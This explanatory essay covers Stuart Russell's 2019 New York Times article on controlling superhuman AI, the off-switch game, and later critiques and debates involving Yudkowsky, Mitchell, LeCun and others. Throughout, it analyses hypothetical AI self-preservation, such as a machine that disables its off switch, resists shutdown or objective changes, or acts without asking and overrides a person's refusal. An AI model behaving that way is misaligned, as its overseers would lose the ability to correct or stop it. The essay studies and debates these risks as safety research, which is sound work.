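# Stuart Russell's 2019 New York Times article "How to Stop Superhuman A.I. Before It Stops Us"

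## What the article argues

"How to Stop Superhuman A.I. Before It Stops Us" is an opinion article that the computer scientist Stuart Russell published in The New York Times on 8 October 2019. It concerns superhuman AI, meaning AI that makes better decisions than people on most important matters. Russell argues that the field of AI defines success wrongly, because it counts a machine as intelligent when it achieves the objective engineers gave it. He warns that if engineers give a superhuman machine a flawed objective, humanity could lose control of its own future. He proposes building machines that pursue people's objectives and remain unsure what those objectives are.

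Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley with a grant of over $5.5 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016). The article came out on the same day as his book *Human Compatible*, which CHAI announced in *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019). The newspaper column condenses the book's case and leaves out nearly all of the technical support.

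Russell opens the article by declaring that the arrival of superhuman machine intelligence will be the biggest event in human history, and possibly the last. He had been making this case for five years. Almost the same words appear in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a 2014 editorial he wrote with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, though there success in creating AI "would be" the biggest event, not "will be". Russell offers no evidence in the article that such machines are coming. The rest of his argument concerns what happens if they do.

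### Competence without consciousness

Russell first explains that he is worried about machines' competence, not about a robot becoming conscious and turning on people, as in films. He argues that machines that use more information and look further ahead than people can will make better decisions in the real world. He had drawn the same contrast in a 2014 comment for the website Edge, part of which appears in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*. There he measured the quality of a decision by the expected utility of its outcome, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for someone. A machine can make good decisions by that measure without feeling anything, so doubts about machine consciousness don't weaken his argument.

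In a summary of Russell's views, Wladawsky-Berger (2022), who writes on innovation and technology, compares the danger to the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima and blames poor development and inadequate testing. This understates Russell's claim, because a reactor that melts down has malfunctioned, while the machine in his argument does what its designers specified. It would therefore get a perfect score on a test of how well it achieves its objective.

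### The standard model

Russell's name for the usual way of building AI is the standard model. On this model a machine is intelligent insofar as we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. The idea is much older than computers, as Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, explains. Aristotle held that people deliberate about means and take the end as settled. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty, proposing that people average the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility in the eighteenth, and in the twentieth John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules of consistency acts as if maximising expected utility. In symbols, a rational agent picks the action *a* for which

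EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

is largest. The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*; P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome after the action, and U(*o*) is its utility. In the standard model people write down U in advance, and the machine treats it as complete and certain. That makes U a fixed objective.

Russell says other fields work the same way. Control systems for jumbo jets minimise deviations from level flight, statistical algorithms minimise prediction errors, companies maximise quarterly returns, and governments try to raise economic growth. One could object that engineers and economists have long lived with imperfect objectives and survived. Russell answers that, until recently, AI was not especially smart and was mostly confined to the laboratory.

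The formula helps to explain why that protection wears off. Under the standard model, progress in AI means better estimates of P and better search through the possible actions, but not a better U. A strong machine with a badly chosen U finds the extreme, highest-scoring actions that a weak machine seldom finds. Russell (2014) put the point more formally in his Edge comment *Of myths and moonshine*. When a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values.

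Suppose a system must divide 100 hectares among farms, houses and forest, and its objective counts only the harvest. The best plan gives all 100 hectares to farms. Nobody asked for the houses and forest to be removed, but any land they occupy reduces the harvest. The "often" in Russell's statement is a fair qualification, because a variable that does not compete with the objective for anything need not change.

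In the article's main example, Russell imagines a superintelligent climate-control system whose job is to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and whose solution is to reduce the human population to zero. The designers included carbon dioxide in the objective but left out the number of people, which strongly affects it. The example shows that a sensible-sounding goal, taken literally, can permit a catastrophe, but not how likely one is. Designers could forbid harm to people, but the question is then whether they can also list everything else that matters. Russell assumes in the article that they cannot, though in *If We Succeed* he allows an exception for puzzles, games and other settings narrow enough for people to state the whole objective correctly.

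Milder errors of this kind occur in ordinary software. *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019), a set of slides from early that year, describes image classifiers that treat every mistake as equally bad, even labelling a person as a gorilla. After such an error, the company spends millions repairing its reputation. The only present-day harm described in the article itself comes from social media, where Russell says that algorithms maximise clicks by manipulating people's preferences, with disastrous results for democracy. He cites no study or figure for this.

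In his book and talks, though not in the article, Russell explains the flaw through the legend of King Midas. In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, a TED talk, Russell (2017) recalls that Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. His food, drink and relatives turned to gold, and he starved. The King Midas problem is getting exactly what one asked for and finding that it is not what one wanted. Russell pairs the legend with a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. In his interview with Conn, he also imagined a robot that would have asked Midas whether he meant his food and family too. "What we ask for is evidence for what we really want," he told her, and his remedy is based on that idea.

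### Why people could not just switch it off

People who saw a climate machine going wrong would presumably try to switch it off, and Russell reports that many AI researchers consider this a sufficient answer. Alan Turing raised the possibility in 1951 without putting much faith in it, as Russell recounts in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an extract from the book. In the Times article, Russell replies that this is like planning to beat a superhuman chess or Go program by playing better moves. He argues that the machine will foresee how people might interfere and will act first.

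This reply depends on the idea of an instrumental goal, something worth pursuing because it helps with almost any other goal. In slides for a January conference, Russell (2017) named two, staying in existence and acquiring more resources. His usual example is a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so protecting its off switch improves its chances, even if no designer has programmed an instinct for survival.

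A short calculation shows when the machine has an incentive to disable its off switch. Let V be the value of finishing the task, as measured by the machine's objective. Let *p* be the probability that someone will switch the machine off first, and *c* the value lost, on the same measure, by disabling the switch. Leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − *p*)V on average, and disabling it is worth V − *c*, so disabling it is worth more whenever *p*V is greater than *c*. If the objective includes only coffee, *c* is close to zero, and even a small chance of being switched off gives the machine a reason to disable the switch.

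This argument is sound for a machine that can represent its own off switch and has some means of reaching it. The chess comparison is weaker support, because chess players start with equal pieces, while people would start with control of the buildings, the power supply and the networks. Russell assumes that a large enough advantage in planning outweighs that control. He gave one reason in his June 2016 Scientific American essay, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, where he wrote that nobody has yet invented a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans, let alone superintelligent machines.

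### Machines that pursue our objectives

As a remedy, Russell proposes a new definition, under which machines are beneficial insofar as we can expect their actions to achieve *our* objectives. This definition combines three principles he had set out in the Scientific American essay and the TED talk. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values as fully as possible, it does not know at first what those values are, and it learns about them by observing the choices people make. Russell uses "values" to mean simply whatever people would prefer their lives to be like.

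On Russell's account, the definition implies that the machine is uncertain about the objectives, because they are in people, some eight billion of them and generations yet unborn, and not in the machine. This changes how the machine should interpret an order. According to the slides for *Provably Beneficial AI*, a request for coffee suggests that, other things being equal, the person values coffee more than the machine would otherwise have supposed, but it does not make coffee the only thing that matters. In the same slides, Russell describes a break with his own textbook. In the first three editions, people gave the machine its objective, while in the fourth, which had not yet been published, the objective is a latent variable, which the machine cannot observe and has to infer.

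Russell argues that because of this uncertainty, such machines will always defer to humans, however intelligent they become. They will ask permission before acting, accept correction and let people switch them off. He reasons that a person switches a machine off only when it is about to do something the person does not want. A machine that aims at what the person wants, but may be mistaken about it, therefore does better by leaving the decision to the person.

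The article contains no proof of this, and Russell's technical statements are more guarded than the word "always". The result comes from the off-switch game, a small mathematical model in which a machine may act, switch itself off or let a person decide. In 2022 Russell stated that an uncertain robot has a "nonnegative" incentive to let people switch it off, which means the incentive can be zero. In the TED talk he tied the size of the incentive to the machine's degree of uncertainty, which suggests that it shrinks as the machine learns. He also does not want unconditional obedience. When Chris Anderson of TED asked whether engineers could hard-wire a rule of complying with any human who tries to switch the machine off, Russell called it a terrible idea and asked him to imagine a self-driving car with a five-year-old on board. The machine must therefore judge who is trying to switch it off,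 and the word "always" is accurate only if it judges well.

A machine will defer to people only if it also keeps receiving information about their preferences while it runs. If it thinks its owner is equally likely to value speed or quiet, and has no way of finding out which, it can maximise the average of the two possibilities. It then behaves just like a machine with a fixed objective. Russell grants this equivalence in *If We Succeed* and points out that it breaks down when the machine can get more evidence about what people want.

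### Research, regulation and the bus driver

Russell accepts that putting the new model into practice will take a great deal of research, and he names several tasks. One is to develop "minimally invasive" ways for machines to make decisions, so that they leave alone the parts of the world whose value they do not know. In his slides, Russell justifies this caution by arguing that the world already reflects people acting on their preferences, so interference usually makes things worse.

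Machines must also learn people's underlying preferences from behaviour that often doesn't reflect them. Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, made a move that lost him a game against a computer, and an observer who assumed he was perfectly rational would conclude that he wanted to lose. The third task is to weigh the conflicting desires of different people. In the TED talk, Russell imagines a robot that leaves its hungry owner to make his own dinner because people in South Sudan need its help more.

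In the 2022 essay, Russell adds a difficulty for the new definition. Human preferences change with experience, and a machine might gradually mould them into a form that is easier to satisfy. This is close to what he accuses social-media algorithms of doing. A machine that achieves our objectives by altering them would technically meet the new definition, so the definition needs a rule about whether to count the preferences people have now or those they will have later. Russell raises this question but leaves it open.

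Russell estimates in the article that all this could take a decade, but doesn't explain how he arrives at the figure. His case depends less on the date than on having the new model in place before AI exceeds human abilities in the areas that matter. He also calls for regulation to ensure that developers adopt provably safe systems and retire the others, but doesn't say who would check the proofs. His later essay is more specific and less hopeful. In it, he writes that researchers must first agree on designs so that policy-makers have something concrete to require. He is "less sanguine" about enforcement, because someone bent on power could remove the safeguards, and the world has a poor record against malicious software.

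If the effort fails, Russell sees a choice between curtailing AI research, with the loss of its benefits, and risking the loss of human control. He notes that some sceptics prefer to carry on as before because they think superintelligent machines will never arrive. He compares them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff as fast as he can, with all of humanity on board, and assures the passengers that the fuel will run out first. The comparison shows how odd it is for a field to work towards a goal and offer its own likely failure as the reason not to prepare, though it isn't evidence that the machines will arrive. In the extract from the book, Russell supports the same point with the example of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. When to start work depends on how long a defence takes to build as well as on the date of impact.

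Russell's bus driver analogy does not address the objection that superhuman machines may be possible but would not be dangerous. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, made that objection in the same newspaper three weeks later, arguing that a machine so capable would not pursue a goal so stupidly.

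## Would a machine unsure of our wishes let itself be switched off?

Mitchell's objection concerns the danger, but Russell's remedy can also be questioned. His promise that uncertain machines will defer depends on a theorem from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, and the theorem holds only under certain assumptions. Some of the people who have since found gaps in it fear superhuman AI as much as he does, and Russell co-wrote one paper on the theorem's limits.

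### The off-switch game

An assistance game is a mathematical model with two players, a person and a machine, who both receive the person's utility as their payoff. At the start, only the person knows what produces that utility, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does. Researchers first called the model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and some of the titles below use that name.

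In the simplest case, the off-switch game, the machine is considering a single action whose utility to the person is U. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it, which yields U, or switch the machine off, which yields 0. Disabling the off switch counts as acting at once, because it takes away the person's chance to intervene. The person knows U, while the machine has only a probability for each value U might have.

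Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action of utility U, and let E stand for the average over the machine's beliefs. The machine's incentive to defer is then

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

The first term is the value of asking, and the second is the value of acting at once or switching off, whichever is better. The machine should ask when Δ is positive.

A rational person allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative. Asking then yields U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least as much as the machine would get by acting at once or by switching itself off, so Δ cannot be negative. Δ is positive if the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never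 has negative expected value.

Russell's book illustrates the theorem with a hotel booking, an example that *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells. A machine is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and it considers every utility from −40 to 60 equally likely. Booking is worth 10 on average and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking, so Δ is 8. This gain comes from Alice's ability to refuse, which prevents a 40% chance of an average loss of 20.

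The machine gains from waiting because Alice's decision depends on how good the hotel is for her. If lightning cancelled 40% of bookings at random, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the machine would do better to protect itself from the lightning. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a machine's utility function so that it would accept being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the best result of that work as a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. A machine that treats the switch as a source of information has a positive reason to leave it alone.

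### Certainty and human error

The incentive to ask can be very small. Suppose the machine considers every utility from −10 to 90 equally likely, so that it is 90% sure Alice wants the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the incentive falls from 8 to 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern for bell-shaped beliefs, where the incentive, Δ, shrinks to zero as the machine becomes certain.

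With a perfectly rational person, Δ still never drops below zero, but real people make mistakes. If the machine is certain that the hotel is worth 10 and expects Alice to refuse by accident 5% of the time, asking is worth 9.5 and acting is worth 10. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and good reason to doubt the toddler's judgement. According to the paper, it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

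They also worked out how uncertainty and error trade off. Suppose the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) measures how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow an action as it gets better, and C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with the person's ability to tell good actions from bad. The second term is the expected loss if the person overruled the machine at random.

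To keep the first term large, designers could make the machine more uncertain than its evidence justifies. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, such a machine asks more often but achieves less for its user, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption of a normal distribution and allowed any pattern of human error. They found that the machine's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, the probability that the person correctly approves a good action, and the probability that the person correctly refuses a bad one. Asking the person is better than acting directly when the harm prevented by correct refusals is greater than the benefit lost through mistaken ones.

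Neth shows how few mistakes this can take. Let Alice give the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she wants the hotel. For the machine that is 90% sure, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This is more than 40 only if ε is below about 1.2%. The same calculation for the original hotel example gives 18 − 26ε, compared with 10, so the less confident machine in that example would keep asking unless Alice was wrong more than about 31% of the time. A sufficiently confident machine will have no reason to ask, however rarely people err.

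An error rate above 1% is plausible. The machine may mishear Alice, and she may lie, deceive herself or have a strategic reason to hide what she wants. Designers could make the machine always defer by building it to assume that people never make mistakes. But *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) points out that it would then also trust a mistaken approval and learn the wrong lesson from it.

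### Listening without obeying

Neth's result is consistent with the principle that free information never hurts, because a machine that defers does more than learn Alice's answer. It also gives up the option of booking after she has refused.

Suppose Alice answers wrongly 2% of the time. If she refuses, the machine calculates a 16% chance that she does want the hotel. Booking gains 45 points if she wants it and loses 5 if she doesn't, so booking against her refusal is still worth nearly 3 points on average. The machine would therefore book whatever she answered. Hearing her answer does not lower the expected value, but committing to obey it lowers that value from 40 to about 39.7.

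Russell has a good reply to this. The machine's purpose is to satisfy Alice's preferences, and overruling her serves that purpose if the machine correctly recognises her refusal as a mistake, just as we wouldn't want the car to obey the toddler. Neth accepts this reply for a machine whose starting beliefs are reasonable.

If people never err, the machine will ask them before acting as long as it thinks the action could be either good or bad, so its starting beliefs hardly matter. Once people can err, those beliefs determine whether it asks at all. Russell wanted machines to be uncertain because people cannot write down the right objective, but Neth argues that it is presumably just as hard to write down the right starting beliefs about what people want. He uses an example from Russell's book, in which a machine could stop climate change with a plan that permanently turns the sky orange, and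 the machine will not ask people first if it is confident enough that they would accept this.

Faulty programming can have the same effect. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed cases in which mistakes in the machine's model of what is rewarding remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Carey was an assistant research fellow, summarised the paper in *New paper* as four scenarios that violate the conditions Soares and colleagues had set for "corrigibility", a machine's willingness to accept correction and shutdown.

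Neth also doubts that every advanced machine would value information. The standard result assumes a machine that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Some decision rules give extra weight to the worst case, and a machine following one may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a machine could not be sure of doing it. Neth doesn't estimate how often any of this would lead a machine not to defer, but he argues that one failure could be irreversible, and that those who offer a proof should show that its assumptions hold.

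### When the machine has learned enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, is at least as worried about superhuman AI as Russell is, but doubts that uncertainty would keep it under control. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the objection. Suppose a machine has three theories of what people want and starts acting on one of them. Its programmers rush towards the off switch, so it concludes that this theory is wrong. It cannot tell which of the other two is right, but the programmers can, so letting them take over looks better than guessing.

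However, the machine could also avoid being switched off, study people until it has learned all it can about their preferences, and then act on what it has learned. It would judge this better than shutting down, and if it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist now, while it is still uncertain. People will like what it does if its method of learning is sound, but if the method is flawed, the machine will settle on a wrong answer and defend it as it would a fixed objective.

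This argument is based on a gap that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. In their game, the machine learns about U only from the person's decision about the switch. They write that with other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the hotel example, a machine that could learn Alice's exact preferences from her past trips would book only when she wanted the hotel, which is worth 18, the same as asking her. If asking has any drawback, including a chance that she answers wrongly, it is worth less than deciding without her.

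In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) studied a version in which the person first sends the machine a set of choices, from which it estimates her utility. They proved that if asking her lowers the payoff at all, a machine with no uncertainty never asks, even when she is perfectly rational. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which machines learned from 30 noisy choices. Machines that kept only their single best estimate never deferred, while machines that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. These results support half of Russell's claim. When people make mistakes, a machine must be uncertain to defer, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

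The original game also lasts only one round. Freedman and Gleave imagine one that lasts 100. The machine proposes an action in the first round, and the person tells it to shut down. It learns that this action was bad, but another might turn out well in the 99 rounds left, so it stays on and proposes something else. They fix this case by letting the person answer "wait", which separates rejecting a proposal from ordering a shutdown. They also observe that the machines in their examples usually fail cautiously, by pausing or looking for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the action the person has just rejected.

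Russell answered Yudkowsky in an exchange published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He pointed out that staying switched on to observe people is itself an action. Nobody needs to object if that action is certain to be harmless, but if it uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line, the machine cannot be sure that people would allow it, so it has a reason to ask.

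Russell also argues that the machine could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given the true one a probability of zero. Even then, it might settle on an objective so close to the true one that people get 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. One objection is that designers would still have to write a flawless rule for learning preferences. Russell replies that this is real progress because the rule is easier to write than the preferences themselves, just as it is easier to write down a method for finding square roots than to work out the root of a trillion-digit number in one's head.

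Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning preferences would be simpler than a full list of them. But he argues that a machine stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. If it has learned the wrong objective by then, having learned it from people will not make it accept shutdown. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement depends on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

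Russell's figure of 99.9% does not settle the question, because he measures the error by its result and so assumes that it is nearly harmless. There is reason to doubt this, since he himself criticizes the standard model on the grounds that leaving one thing out of an objective can lead to an extreme outcome. His point about starting beliefs is stronger, because a machine that takes a wide range of human preferences seriously is much less likely to rule out the true ones. But in making this point, he also concedes that designers have to get something right in advance.

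### What the person cannot see

In the original game the person knows everything the machine knows, but superhuman machines would presumably know a great deal that people don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, studies what happens when each side has information the other lacks. In its examples, the person is perfectly rational and both sides share the same payoff, so no failure comes from human error or conflicting aims.

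In their main example, a machine helps a person delete files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The machine knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy, written for 1.0, or modern, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs for running the code are as follows.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
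| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the machine always asks. The person cannot tell which code it has, so she goes by the average for her version. The average is −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. Overall, asking every time is worth 1.

The machine can do better by asking only about modern code and running legacy code without permission. Legacy code then yields +3 or −1. The person refuses modern code on version 1.0, which yields 0, and accepts it on version 2.0, which yields +5. The average payoff is 7/4. A machine that serves this person as well as it can will therefore sometimes act without her permission, even though she always chooses rationally.

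Garber and colleagues show that the machine can ask less often when the person knows more. In a second example, the versions are 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and the code is type A or type B.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of her version number, the machine does best by always asking. She refuses on both versions that begin with 1 and agrees on 2.0. If she sees the whole number, she still refuses on 1.0, where the average is −2, but agrees on 1.1, where it is +0.5. Her decisions are then better for type B code, where she blocks the loss of 5 and allows the gain of 3, but worse for type A code, where she blocks the gain of 1 and allows the loss of 2. The machine therefore still asks about type B but runs type A without asking. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, and the person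 makes fewer of the decisions.

Complete communication between the machine and the person would help. In the file-deletion game, a machine that could tell the person which code it had could ask every time and earn an average of 2, more than with either earlier plan. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine able to pass on everything it has observed can always defer without doing worse, but that a channel with limited capacity can make it defer less. A machine that took in far more than any person could follow would have to rely on a limited channel.

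Russell's reply about the toddler seems to apply here too, since the person is better off when the machine acts on its own. Garber and colleagues answer that a model's payoffs may leave out things people care about, and that a machine that avoids shutdown to raise an incomplete payoff is concerning. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### Making deference a rule

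Some researchers now try to secure deference directly. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) start from a dilemma they credit to Elliott Thornley. A machine that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to stop people from pressing it, and one that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed. A machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. They propose ranking a shutdown instruction strictly above every other aim, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying it.

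Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, similarly ranks five separate aims, including deference, truthfulness, keeping the switch within people's reach and the task itself. He proves that a machine built this way accepts correction in a single round of the partially observable game, where Garber and colleagues found that an ordinary assistant sometimes would not.

These designs give up part of Russell's idea, because the machine defers even when it is sure what people want. They also come close to the hard-wired obedience that he rejected at TED. Designers would still have to specify correctly, in advance, whose instructions the machine should follow.

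## The case that the danger is misconceived

Yudkowsky rejects Russell's remedy because he thinks the danger is harder to avert than Russell does. Other critics think Russell has misunderstood the danger. Some argue that a truly intelligent machine would also have good sense, and others argue that a machine will not seek power unless someone builds that drive into it. Most of them were responding to Russell's book, or to arguments he had made for years. Melanie Mitchell, however, responded to the article as well as the book, in the New York Times on 31 October 2019.

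### Intelligence as a single whole

Mitchell, in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, doubts that the kind of mind Russell imagines could exist. It would have the flexibility of human intelligence and the speed, precision and programmability of a computer, yet lack the common sense to see what is wrong with the climate machine's plan. She argues that emotions, desires and a sense of self are hard to separate from the ability to reason in people. Even biases that look like defects may be part of what makes people generally intelligent, though she admits she can't prove this.

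If she is right, engineers could not simply insert objectives into a generally intelligent machine. Its objectives would develop with the rest of its intelligence, through living in human society and culture. The common sense, values and social judgement it needed to be intelligent would also restrain it.

To show how intuitions about intelligence can mislead, Mitchell cites *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asks whether a thinking computer will be able to add fast and answers "perhaps not". A person's neurons carry out elaborate calculations, but nobody can load a grocery bill into them and read off the total. Thought takes place at a higher level, without access to the processes underneath, and a mind with that access would be overwhelmed. Mitchell concludes that a thinking computer could likewise contain fast arithmetic circuits and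 be unable to use them.

The example doesn't fully support her conclusion. A shopper who can't directly use her neurons to add can use a calculator, and so could a thinking machine. Russell's argument also requires only that machines make better decisions than people, not that they can inspect their own circuits.

In the extract from his book, which came out the same month, Russell rejects the idea that intelligent machines would develop the right goals on their own. He relies on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a self-driving car that becomes a better driver does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

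The car is a weak answer to Mitchell because she sets aside narrow machines like it. But even if objectives do grow out of culture, her reassuring conclusion doesn't follow, because plenty of people with common sense and social judgement have grown up in human society and still pursued terrible aims. Her premise would also damage Russell's remedy, because if engineers can't insert objectives, they can't insert the objective of satisfying people's preferences.

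Mitchell expects general AI to take "many decades, if not centuries". Without more insight into intelligence, she argues, speculation about aligning AI belongs to science fiction and cannot guide policy. She and Russell were closer on timing than their articles suggest. In a recorded conversation for the Future of Life Institute, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Russell said he was "reasonably confident" that superintelligent AI would arrive by the end of the century, later than most experts expected.

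Russell and his critics differ more over whether to prepare for something so distant. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, had compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that AI research is more like a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

### Mitchell's later views

In a 2022 essay for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, Mitchell again objected to an imagined superintelligence that is "oddly mechanical" and has no goals of its own. In March 2026 she told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that politicians were making policy based on claims that AI systems are devious and scheming. She also said that people's generality comes more from being embedded in a society than from their individual intelligence, and that language models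 still lack the "world models" they need to deal with new situations. She does worry that people will trust machines too much and hand control to them.

Mitchell's most recent statements stress how little AI resembles a human mind. In *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), she points out that a person's skill at one task often predicts skill at similar ones, while AI tools can excel at one problem and fail at another much like it. She described AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms in an August podcast, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She proposed studying it with methods that psychologists use on babies and animals.

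This is hard to reconcile with Mitchell's reply to Russell. If machines can become highly capable by non-human means, and can have some skills without others that accompany them in people, then great ability is poor evidence of common sense or good values. She could answer that such machines lack general intelligence, and that her 2019 claim was only about machines that have it. But a machine without a well-rounded mind would still be dangerous in the way Russell fears if it planned far better than people and gave no weight to most of what matters to them.

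### Knowing what people want, and acting on it

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. By similar reasoning, one might expect a machine clever enough to defeat humanity to work out that nobody wanted it to.

Russell replies that the machine may understand those problems perfectly well. If its objective leaves them out, they are "none of its concern".

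In the expected-utility formula, knowing what people want improves P, the machine's predictions, but the machine ranks outcomes by U, its utility function. A climate machine could predict exactly how people would resist its plan and use that knowledge to get round them. Confidence tricksters succeed in much the same way, by understanding what their victims want.

The objection counts against stories in which a machine misunderstands a sentence, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on a misunderstanding. A machine that used its knowledge of people's wishes to decide what to do would be the kind he wants engineers to build.

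### Machines that never evolved

On 26 September 2019, twelve days before Russell's article, Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator* by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that AI never had to evolve, so it did not develop the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate. In their view, intelligence does not create such a drive, any more than horns do.

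LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, where Russell and others challenged it. Ben Pace preserved the thread in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell restated his coffee example as a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses a series of actions to collect rewards. In this version, a person might switch the agent off, but the agent has a button that switches off that person, and the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing it.

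LeCun replied that the robot's interest in survival would end once it had delivered the coffee. He thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and incompetent not to include a way to add more. If the safeguards failed, people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine solely to neutralise it. Zador added that a robot that isn't omnipotent would risk retaliation if it killed people, and an omnipotent one could just shield its off switch instead. Russell responded that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he is trying to prevent.

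In the earlier calculation, a machine gains by disabling its off switch when *p*V is greater than *c*. Retaliation raises *c*, and so does a penalty that designers write into the objective. If the task is worth 100 and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch the machine off, any penalty above 1 is enough. LeCun is therefore right that a harm is easy to prevent once designers foresee it and can describe it. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many caveats to add explicitly, and that people have strong economic reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

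LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He took this to show that people can change an objective when problems appear. Russell replied that the example supported his own argument, because Facebook's platform reached billions of people and its designers had still given it the wrong objective. When Russell retold the story in the Future of Life Institute conversation, he said LeCun had admitted that clicks were "the incorrect objective". In the transcript of their original exchange, Russell says this himself, and LeCun calls the episode unremarkable.

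Correcting mistakes as they appear works only while people can still change the machine's objective. Facebook's engineers could change their algorithm's objective because such algorithms, Russell says, don't know that human beings exist. A more capable machine might resist. Russell observed in the 2020 conversation that an agent can expect not to achieve its current objectives if someone changes them, so it has no obvious reason to accept the change.

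LeCun suggested that this was where they really disagreed. He accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of an objective and that people must be able to update it. But he saw little risk of accidentally producing a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to modify. He also pointed out that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. He thought they were "arguing about the sex of angels" as long as nobody had the beginnings of a design for one.

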